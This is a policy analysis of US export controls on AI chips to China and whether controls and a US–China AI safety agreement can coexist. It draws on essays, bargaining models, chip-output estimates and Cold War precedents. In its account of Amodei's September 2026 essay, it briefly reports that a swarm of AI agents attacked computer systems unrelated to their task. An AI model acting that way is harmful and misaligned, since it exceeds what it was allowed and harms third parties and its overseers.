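Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports both strict controls and a safety agreement with China. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* discusses only the controls. He forecast that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have those chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China could take the lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China did not have them, the United States and its allies would be the only ones with such systems, at least for a while. They might then make their lead last, because AI can help to build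 better AI.

Amodei concluded that well-enforced export controls were the only thing that could keep millions of chips from China. He reasoned that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but not a hundred billion. In a footnote, he added that the controls were meant to prevent military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits. A year later, as Washington moved to allow H200 sales, he said that allowing them was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

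Amodei proposed a bargain with China in an essay published in late 2024, but not in his 2025 essay. A coalition of democracies would use chip controls to gain a clear advantage, then offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually do best to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei likened this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

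Amodei's position on cooperation had changed by September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress, partly because AI was speeding up AI research and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The last of the three steps he proposed is for democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", with attention to how anyone would verify compliance. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to block smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He thought such measures could significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

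In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He restates the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Like McGuire, he does not offer chips in exchange for limits.

Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, in early 2025 that supporting controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed". He argued that a country with a long lead can slow down and test its models, while one with a rival close behind may not dare to. Anthropic made a related argument in May 2026, when it proposed securing a lead of 12 to 24 months and said this would also help engagement with Chinese experts on safety.

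This explains why the leader might be willing to slow down, but not why the country behind would agree to do so while the leader was trying to increase its lead. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to defend itself look aggressive to others, who respond in kind. Anthropic also gains commercially if its Chinese competitors are short of chips, although McGuire, who doesn't run an AI company, supports much the same policy.

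### The case that controls prevent an agreement

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that US chip export controls were flawed from the start. Researchers had first proposed restricting computing power to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. Around 2021 and 2022, American policymakers and think tanks began using the idea to target China. But China is home to many of the leading developers, so safety rules that excluded its government and companies could not work worldwide.

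Triolo describes several ways the controls hinder such rules. American blacklists make it harder for Chinese organisations to attend international meetings on AI. Leading American companies work ever more closely with their government and publish less, so outsiders find it harder to judge how near anyone is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. He also feared that American efforts to contain China would wreck the British initiative that began with a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and led governments to set up a network of AI safety institutes.

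Triolo also argues that the controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and says Hendrycks's co-author Eric Schmidt has more or less conceded this. In his view, Chinese companies would be short of chips until domestic production relieved the shortage. Triolo reports that some supporters of controls now think a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear. He expects AGI, or something close to it, well before then.

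His most serious warning is about Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips for the leading American companies. If Beijing believed those companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. Either government might also attack the other's data centres, by hacking or by force. He would instead start with regular talks between the two governments on AGI. To build confidence, the United States could ease controls on some hardware, such as chips for running trained models. Chinese companies would join the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that leading American developers set up.

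Triolo is more convincing on why China must take part than on why it has not. At a 2025 meeting in Singapore, researchers from several countries, including China, agreed on priorities for AI safety research. No leading Chinese developer attended, and he concedes that the Chinese government's position was unclear. The controls may have kept the companies away, but so might indifference or official caution. His warnings about self-reliance and Taiwan also apply at different times. If China soon makes enough chips of its own, the American lead that might provoke it over Taiwan will shrink. The danger there is greatest if the controls work and Beijing expects them to keep working.

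Chinese officials and scholars made Triolo's case more bluntly after Amodei's September essay. China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI, Stan reported. A Global Times editorial called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The foreign ministry also objected, ABC News reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while seeking to slow its progress, according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University attributed Amodei's position partly to competition from Chinese open-source models.

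State media chose these speakers, so their agreement mainly shows the line Beijing wants to present. A private exchange is more informative. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, an American advocate of such a deal, recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

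McGuire cites Chinese military strategists who think that Soviet concessions in arms control weakened Moscow and contributed to its decline. He takes this as evidence that China won't negotiate in good faith until it has to. But strategists who draw that lesson from the Soviet case are likely to see a deal that the United States offers from a position of strength as an attempt to weaken China.

### The case that no agreement could work

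Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the aim that McGuire and Triolo share. They wrote the paper in July for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank where Michaela Dodge is a researcher. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies.

They argue that arms control depends on counting objects and capping their number, whereas AI is a general capability. The same model could write a legal brief or a fraudulent email campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to cheat. American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Because China is behind, it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They compare China with Germany under the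 Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union.

Dodge and Hochberg also point out that some of the technology and training spread by Atoms for Peace, the programme Amodei cited as a model, ended up in weapons programmes. They conclude that the United States should deny China chips, cloud access, software and skilled staff as broadly as it can, and press its allies to do the same. They cite estimates that the West's hold on key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten.

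The paper discloses that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote its part on the state of AI, which includes the argument that nobody can inspect or cap computing power. That argument fits poorly with the paper's own proposal. To deny China cloud access and recover control of "the chips already in the wild", officials would need to know where the chips are and who uses them, and a cap on training would require much the same information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a cap, which the United States and China would lead and inspectors would check partly by tracking chips. American law binds American exporters but not Chinese data centres, so the objection to a cap is mainly about whether China would allow inspections.

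Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with McGuire about what China wants. They say China has a strong preference for international arms control on AI, while he says it views arms control with extreme scepticism. Each side uses its claim to support denial. China has promoted international bodies, including a World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed in July 2025, but joining such a body need not limit anyone's models. If Beijing hoped to use a treaty to hold back the country leading in AI, it would have reason to propose a cap on training.

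### A bargaining model of the race

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war is costly to both sides, there should always be some settlement that each prefers to fighting, and asked why states sometimes fail to find it. The same question applies to an AI race if both sides would rather avoid its costs and dangers.

Suppose the race is for a prize worth 100. A side that refuses a deal can expect its chance of winning times 100, minus what racing costs it. It will accept no less than that in a settlement:

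minimum share = 100 × (own estimate of winning) − cost of racing

A deal is possible when the smallest shares the two sides would accept add up to 100 or less. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Situation | US estimate of its own chance | China's estimate of its own chance | Cost to US / China | US needs | China needs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both think the US is well ahead | 80% | 20% | 15 / 15 | 65 | 5 | 70: deal |
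| China is confident too | 80% | 60% | 15 / 15 | 65 | 45 | 110: no deal |
| China loses some confidence | 80% | 50% | 15 / 15 | 65 | 35 | 100: just possible |
| China is confident, but a deal would lift controls that cost it 10 | 80% | 60% | 15 / 25 | 65 | 35 | 100: just possible |
| China is confident, but both fear the race more | 80% | 60% | 20 / 20 | 60 | 40 | 100: just possible |
| Both think they are evenly matched | 50% | 50% | 15 / 15 | 35 | 35 | 70: deal |

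McGuire thinks no deal is possible yet because China is confident that it can catch up, and that pressure would lower China's estimate of its own chances until a deal became possible. But a deal is just as possible when both sides think they are evenly matched as when both think the United States is far ahead. Whether a deal exists depends on how far the two sides' estimates conflict, and the size of the lead affects only who gets the larger share. McGuire therefore needs to show that a wide gap is easier for both sides to recognise than a narrow one. That is plausible, but pressure can also raise American confidence. If Washington came to put its chance at 95% while China still put its own at 40%, they would need 80 and 25, which is more than 100 between them, and there would again be no deal.

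The two governments cannot simply compare estimates because, as Fearon pointed out, each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate. Triolo fears that secrecy in the leading laboratories makes this worse.

Export controls can also make a deal possible because they leave China worse off if it refuses, but only if accepting would lift them. If Washington intends to keep the controls even after a deal, they harm China equally whether or not it signs. People who would offer China chips as part of an agreement can therefore argue that the controls give it a reason to sign, but McGuire and Amodei can't, because they would keep the controls. Washington would also lose this leverage if it had already allowed the chip sales in exchange for a share of the revenue.

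In these examples, fear of the race itself does as much as pressure to make a deal possible. Raising each side's loss from racing from 15 to 20 makes a deal barely possible, even though China remains as confident as before. Amodei's warnings about uncontrolled agents could have this effect if Chinese leaders believed them. So could the shock that McGuire would rather not wait for.

Goldstein and Salib raise a difficulty that the formula leaves out. Under the formula, China should accept as little as 5 when both sides think the United States is well ahead. But if China's leaders would refuse any permanent second place, and so reject anything below, say, 40, then lowering their estimate of their chances would not help. The United States would still want 65, and the two demands would total 105, more than the 100 available.

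### When one side expects to fall behind

Two sides that agree on their current chances of winning a conflict may still fail to make a deal if they expect those chances to change. Fearon called this a commitment problem, because a state that is growing stronger can promise not to demand better terms later, but nobody can hold it to that promise.

Suppose the winner of an AI race gets a prize worth 100, and each country loses 15 by racing. Suppose also that both countries put the American chance of winning at 80% now and at 40% in five years, once China makes its own chips, that a race now would be decisive, and that nearly all of the prize comes after those five years. Racing now is then worth 80 − 15 = 65 to the United States. If it signed a deal instead, China could reopen the terms in five years and insist on at least 60 − 15 = 45, leaving the United States at most 55. The United States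 would therefore race now. A lasting split of 75 to 25 would be better for both, but China could not credibly promise to honour it.

A side that expects its chances to fall does better by acting early if the expected fall, in percentage points, is larger than the two losses from racing combined. Here those losses total 30 points, and the expected fall is 40.

Maximum pressure reverses the positions. Suppose China puts its chance at 40% today but expects tighter controls to cut it to 5% within two years. Acting now is worth 40 − 15 = 25. If it waits, the United States will insist on at least 95 − 15 = 80, leaving China no more than 20, so China would do better to act before the pressure takes full effect. This is the reasoning behind Triolo's warning about Taiwan. In McGuire's plan, China negotiates because it believes the United States is pulling away, but the same belief could make it lash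 out while it still can.

Acting early could mean invading Taiwan, but it could also mean a crash programme to make chips, more theft of American technology or sabotage. A war over Taiwan would reduce the value of acting now by far more than 15. If it reduced it by 50, acting now would be worth −10 to China, and waiting would be better. On these figures, a crash programme is much more likely than an invasion, unless Chinese leaders thought that losing the race would be ruinous.

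An agreement can ease the problem by limiting the shift in power. A cap on the size of training runs in both countries would do this, if each could verify the other's compliance. Delivering chips in instalments would also help, because chips go out of date and the supplier could stop deliveries if China cheated. That would work only until China could make comparable chips. China would also need to believe that deliveries would continue, but American policy on the H20 chip changed direction twice within four months of 2025.

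### What would decide between the views

The dispute depends partly on how long the American lead will last. McGuire thinks tighter controls could more than double it, whereas Triolo expects Chinese production to erode it. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that any lead in AI will be durable or decisive, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If the lead is temporary, Washington should bargain before losing it. Yet McGuire says Trump's goal in Beijing should be to prepare for a later agreement rather than to reach one, which makes sense only if the lead grows in the meantime.

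McGuire's own example does not fit his plan well. He writes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis, and that the two governments signed the hotline and partial test ban agreements nine months after it. By then the United States had been far ahead in nuclear weapons for years, and its lead had not produced an agreement. The example is better evidence that a shock leads to agreement than that pressure does, and McGuire would rather not wait for a shock. India's nuclear history is no more encouraging, because the suppliers who denied it technology ended up relaxing their own rule.

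It is also unclear how China behaves in talks while under pressure. According to McGuire, the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 meeting on AI safety, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He concludes that Beijing treats such talks as a way to get technology. Triolo's argument suggests another explanation, that the controls had crowded out discussion of safety. Changes in Chinese behaviour as the controls loosen and tighten would be better evidence. If McGuire is right, China should offer less after a loosening such as the H200 decision and more after a tightening such as the remote-access rule, whereas Triolo would expect the opposite.

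Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, says the United States has to choose between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and expects a policy somewhere in between, which would make the comparison harder to interpret. Dodge and Hochberg's view is easier to test, because a single Chinese data centre open to foreign inspectors would be strong evidence against it. The incident hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 does not require such access.

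## How far the controls have held China back

McGuire and Triolo disagree about how long the American lead will last. The answer depends on how much computing power China can make, buy, smuggle or rent. That amount also affects how much Beijing would value any chips Washington might offer in exchange for limits on AI.

### What Chinese factories produce

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes processors for the latest Ascend chips, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, has begun producing high-bandwidth memory for them.

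Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, most of them much faster. Epoch converts these to "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's TPP by that of an H100, which gives 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share is a little under 4%, or up to 6% at the extremes of Epoch's range.

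Epoch reached the figure of 1.5 million by counting the memory Huawei can get, because a shortage of memory limits how many chips it can finish:

- 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory, which CXMT can supply;
- 430,000 older chips with foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled before the American controls of December 2024 or smuggled in 2025;
- 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
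- 80,000 chips with newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

About a third of this year's chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's earlier output also depended on foreign processors. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC in breach of the controls.

Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1% in 2028. Epoch expects CXMT to raise its capacity for such memory from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, but Nvidia's output is also growing quickly.

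Other estimates for 2026 are similar. McGuire wrote in May that China would make about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms. His December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations put the figure at 4%, but it compared Huawei with Nvidia alone and assumed a deliberately high output of 2 million chips. The Institute for Progress estimated 1% to 2%, according to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank.

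| Estimate for 2026 | Chinese output | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million Huawei chips | Nvidia | Under 4%, at most 6% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | Huawei chips using that memory | Nvidia | About 0.5% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million Huawei chips | Nvidia | 4% |
| Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute | Equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s | US output, equivalent to 6.89 million B300s | 1% to 2% |
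| McGuire | All Chinese output | US firms | About 2% |

The estimates differ mainly over Huawei. A B300 runs at 13,500 teraflops at 4 bits, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, or about 3.4 H100s. At that rate, the Institute for Progress's American total is about 23.5 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as Epoch's figure for Nvidia. The institute's range for Huawei is 210,000 to 550,000, well below Epoch's 880,000. The 750,000 chips with slower memory account for about 380,000 of Epoch's total, which would fall within the institute's range without them.

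Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. McGuire described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, yet Epoch and SemiAnalysis both put that year's output at about that number. Even if Epoch's 2026 figure is too low by half, Huawei will make less than 8% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half the arithmetic of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese versions of the machines until after 2030. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking many more chips into one system. One version of the 950 also matches the H100's memory speed, which helps it run trained models. Training models on Huawei's chips is harder. DeepSeek, a leading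 Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

### Smuggling, renting and Megaspeed

Chinese developers have much more computing power than these factories supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

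Trade records also suggest this. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's collection of findings, *Geopolitics of AI*.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a December article from SemiAnalysis, gives a larger figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. It also uses trade records, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reached China through Malaysia would count as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Some of the servers are ordinary ones, which the controls don't cover, but those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000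 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues value the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can run depends on the model. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 with its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B300, need roughly 2,000 watts each, including servers and cooling. The same power would run 750,000 of them, equivalent to about 2.5 million H100s at 3.4 H100s apiece. Either total exceeds what Huawei will make in 2026, and Nvidia would take between two and a half and six weeks to produce it. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips, the totals could be up to twice as high.

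Renting is harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available for commercial rent. That is the most Chinese companies could have rented from this stock. Renting 7% of it would give them as much computing power as Epoch's middle estimate for smuggling. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

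Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that rented computing power to Chinese customers, shows why officials find it hard to tell renting from smuggling. Until November 2026 such rentals could be legal as long as the chips stayed outside China, but sending them on to China without a licence was a crime. To tell which was happening, officials had to find out where the servers were as well as who had bought them. The November blacklisting does not show how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, reached China, because BIS can list a company if it has only reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting against American interests.

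China's share of AI computing power is larger than its share of chip production because it also has American chips. According to Epoch's data, 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1, while the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's in 2026 is 25 to 1. Chinese companies also use some of the computing power located elsewhere. If they had to rely on Chinese chips alone, they would fall much further behind.

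### The chips Beijing would not let in

Some of China's chip shortage is now Beijing's choice. The Chinese authorities told companies to avoid the H20, and at first they kept out the H200 too. The first H200 deliveries came in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that American licences allowed each approved company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

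By early November several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Two people told Reuters that another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent, the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make this year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

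Chinese companies want more AI chips than they are getting. The price of a server with eight H200s on the unofficial Chinese market roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. The H200 is an older design but is still useful for advanced work. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the same generation. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the controls allow, worth more than $35 billion in total at list price.

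Brookings attributes Beijing's refusal partly to its preference for Chinese chipmakers and partly to officials' expectation that Washington will change its mind again, as it did over the H20. It compares temporarily shutting out better foreign products with China's treatment of payment cards. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years and, despite losing a WTO case over this in 2012, did not let Mastercard process a domestic payment until 2024. By then the Chinese network, UnionPay, was as good as its foreign rivals.

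American controls and Chinese import limits have given Huawei a protected market. It expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications. But protection helps Huawei less than it would help a company short of customers, because Huawei has more orders than it can fill. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admitted this in September, when it brought forward its next training chip by nine months. Extra sales can pay for research and new factories, but SMIC still cannot buy the machines that the controls withhold.

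### Chinese models and the efficiency argument

McGuire, writing in May 2026, did not explain how he measured the eight-month gap he reported between Chinese and American models. A month later, Brookings put Chinese models several months behind on industry benchmarks and blamed limited computing power. It added that many businesses care more about price and ease of use than about having the best model. According to McGuire, Chinese AI companies and government leaders have repeatedly called the export controls the biggest constraint on their progress. They have a political reason to say so, but the unofficial price of H200s and DeepSeek's trouble with R2 suggest that the controls do hold them back.

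An eight-month gap is small compared with a 25-fold difference in chip output. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap by using American chips and, McGuire says, by illicitly training their models to reproduce the abilities of American ones. They have also learned to get more from limited computing power.

Better algorithms and model designs reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and Chatham House argues that these gains have made chip controls an outdated way to hold back AI. Despite the controls, DeepSeek released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, which Chatham House attributes to better memory management and synthetic data. However, according to Brookings, the DeepSeek models that drew wide attention in January 2025 worked best on Nvidia's H20, and Chinese customers had bought hundreds of thousands of those chips. DeepSeek had shown that it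 could manage with weaker American chips, but not that it could manage without American chips altogether. Its later V4 model is designed to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, though running a model is easier than training one.

The usual reply to Chatham House is that American companies can use the same methods on more chips. Epoch argues, for example, that a technique that let Huawei use less memory would also ease Nvidia's memory shortage. Suppose an American laboratory has 10 units of computing power, a Chinese one has 1, and a new method halves the computing power that every task needs. The American laboratory can now do work that used to take 20 units, and the Chinese one can do work that used to take 2. The ratio is unchanged, but the absolute difference has doubled. Larger laboratories can also run more of the experiments that lead to new methods. And since Chinese laboratories publish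 more of their work than American ones do, better methods may spread more easily from China to the United States than the other way.

But efficiency gains do make any particular capability easier to reach. If building a model that could help design a biological weapon took 4 units, the Chinese laboratory could not build it at first but could after two such improvements. Efficiency gains therefore do little to weaken the case for an embargo meant to keep the United States ahead, but they considerably weaken the case for nonproliferation controls meant to keep a dangerous capability out of other countries' hands.

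### Delay, a lasting gap and self-reliance

People who argue over whether the controls "work" often have different effects in mind. The controls could delay China, leave it permanently behind, or push it to make its own chips sooner. China could be years behind and still become self-reliant faster than it would have without the controls.

The evidence is strongest for delay. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the United States would acquire less than 4 times as much. Neither has quite happened, because smugglers still bring in chips and Beijing limits the imports that Washington permits. But the estimates suggest that Chinese companies would have several times as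 much computing power without the controls, provided their government let them buy it.

The effect on models is smaller and harder to isolate. American companies would probably have led anyway, since they started earlier and earn more. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If McGuire is right that Chinese models are eight months behind, the controls have delayed them by eight months at most, unless China would otherwise have been ahead.

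The evidence for a lasting gap consists of forecasts, and few go beyond 2030. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei hopes to catch up mainly through a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits. Brookings reports that Huawei expects this to match TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. TSMC aims to start production on that process by 2029, so Huawei would still be about two years behind if everything went to plan. These forecasts do not show that the gap would survive a Chinese breakthrough in lithography.

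The evidence on self-reliance is mixed. Forkast reports that the research firm Bernstein expects Chinese manufacturers' share of China's AI chip market to rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027. Bernstein also expects Chinese capacity to exceed domestic demand in 2028. Epoch forecasts that Huawei could still be at around 1% of Nvidia's output. Both forecasts could be right, because Chinese manufacturers' market share rises whenever fewer foreign chips come in, and China could make every chip it uses while having far less computing power than the United States.

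The Chinese government set up a national investment fund to build its own chip industry in 2014, long before the controls of October 2022. American restrictions in 2019 had also already pushed Huawei towards Chinese suppliers. Without the later controls, Chinese AI companies would probably have kept buying Nvidia's chips, and Huawei would have had fewer customers. But SMIC could have bought more advanced machines, and CXMT could have expanded sooner. The restrictions on AI chips have therefore sped up the move to Chinese suppliers, while those on chipmaking equipment have limited the quality of the suppliers' products. India's supercomputer programme developed in a similar way, with Indian engineers building the machines around imported processors.

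This makes chipmaking equipment more valuable in a negotiation than the chips Washington has offered so far. Beijing has left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, so it is unlikely to accept limits on its AI in return for more of them. China has no substitute for the most advanced lithography machines and may not have one before 2030. But a lithography machine can keep making new chips long after a delivered chip would be out of date, so Washington would find that concession much harder to reverse if China broke the agreement.

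## Past cases in which denial met negotiation

The United States has previously released technology it was withholding in exchange for promises, including from China. It has also signed arms control treaties with a rival it kept under embargo. These cases test the claim that denying a country technology rules out a later agreement with it, though each differs from AI in ways that limit what we can conclude from it.

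### Soviet treaties signed during the embargo

The United States and the Soviet Union signed all their Cold War arms control treaties while CoCom's embargo was in force. SALT I, signed in May 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers for five years and capped those on submarines. The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, abolished a class of missiles. START I, signed in July 1991, required each side to come down to 6,000 warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers.

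Checks on compliance became stricter with each treaty. For SALT I, each government relied on its own satellites and promised not to obstruct the other's. The INF Treaty allowed foreign inspectors, and START I added more kinds of inspection and regular exchanges of data.

None of the three treaties obliged the West to lift any export controls, but according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, State Department officials at times favoured easing them to encourage Soviet agreement on arms. Companies complained of "light switch" diplomacy, and the allies refused to let CoCom become a political instrument. During the détente of the 1970s, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The machines probably made Soviet missiles more accurate, which SALT I did not prevent because it limited only numbers.

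The timing suggests that the embargo made little difference to the treaties. SALT I was signed while CoCom was loosening the embargo, but the INF Treaty followed years of tightening and was signed in the same year as the scandal over Toshiba's milling machines. Moscow also had other reasons to sign. By 1972 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, so a freeze suited it. By 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to spend less on weapons. The embargo may have added to the economic strain behind this, but Lind and Mastanduno blame that strain mostly on the Soviet system itself.

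Washington could keep its embargo separate from its arms treaties with the Soviet Union because the embargo covered computers, machine tools and similar goods, while the treaties limited missiles, which the Soviet Union built for itself. The United States now withholds advanced chips from China, and inspectors would have to count those same chips under a cap on training runs. China would therefore be accepting a limit on something it already complains of being denied.

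The Soviet Union was also an equal in the weapons under discussion. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. An AI race may offer no such basis for restraint if the leader thinks it could win a lasting monopoly.

### Satellite launches for Chinese missile promises

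In March 1988 American officials discovered that China had secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 missiles, which could fly 2,650 kilometres and which China had designed to carry nuclear warheads. Washington responded with both protests and an offer, according to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a doctoral thesis on US–China talks. China's aerospace companies wanted to launch foreign satellites but had found almost no customers, and American-made satellites needed an export licence to go to China. That September the US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, told Deng Xiaoping that Washington was ready to approve such launches. The launches, at $15 million to $30 million each, were meant to replace some of the income from selling missiles.

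Over the next twelve years the two governments made three more similar bargains, and American sanctions became part of the exchange. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2009), a report for the US Congress, describes the later bargains.

| Date | What China promised | What Washington gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | "Restraint" on missile sales and, in private, no more intermediate-range missiles for the Middle East | Permission to launch American satellites | Chinese firms offered two newer missiles, the M-9 and M-11, to Syria, Pakistan and others |
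| November 1991 and February 1992 | To abide by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | A waiver of sanctions imposed in June 1991 | China sent more M-11 equipment to Pakistan |
| October 1994 | No exports of ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres | A waiver of sanctions imposed in August 1993 | Chinese firms reportedly helped Pakistan build a missile factory |
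| November 2000 | No help to any country developing nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and published export controls | A waiver for past transfers, and renewed licensing of satellite launches | Reported shipments of components to Pakistan led to new sanctions in September 2001; China published its control list in August 2002 |

The first promise was so vague that Carlucci never established what China meant by "intermediate range". Later promises were more precise. The M-11's range was 290 to 300 kilometres, close to the MTCR's limit, so the 1994 statement covered any missile "inherently capable" of reaching that limit. It remained unclear whether China had accepted the regime's detailed list of components as well as its guidelines. A 1996 State Department fact sheet implied that it had, but by 2000, according to a Senate committee, the department was telling Congress that China had accepted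 only the guidelines.

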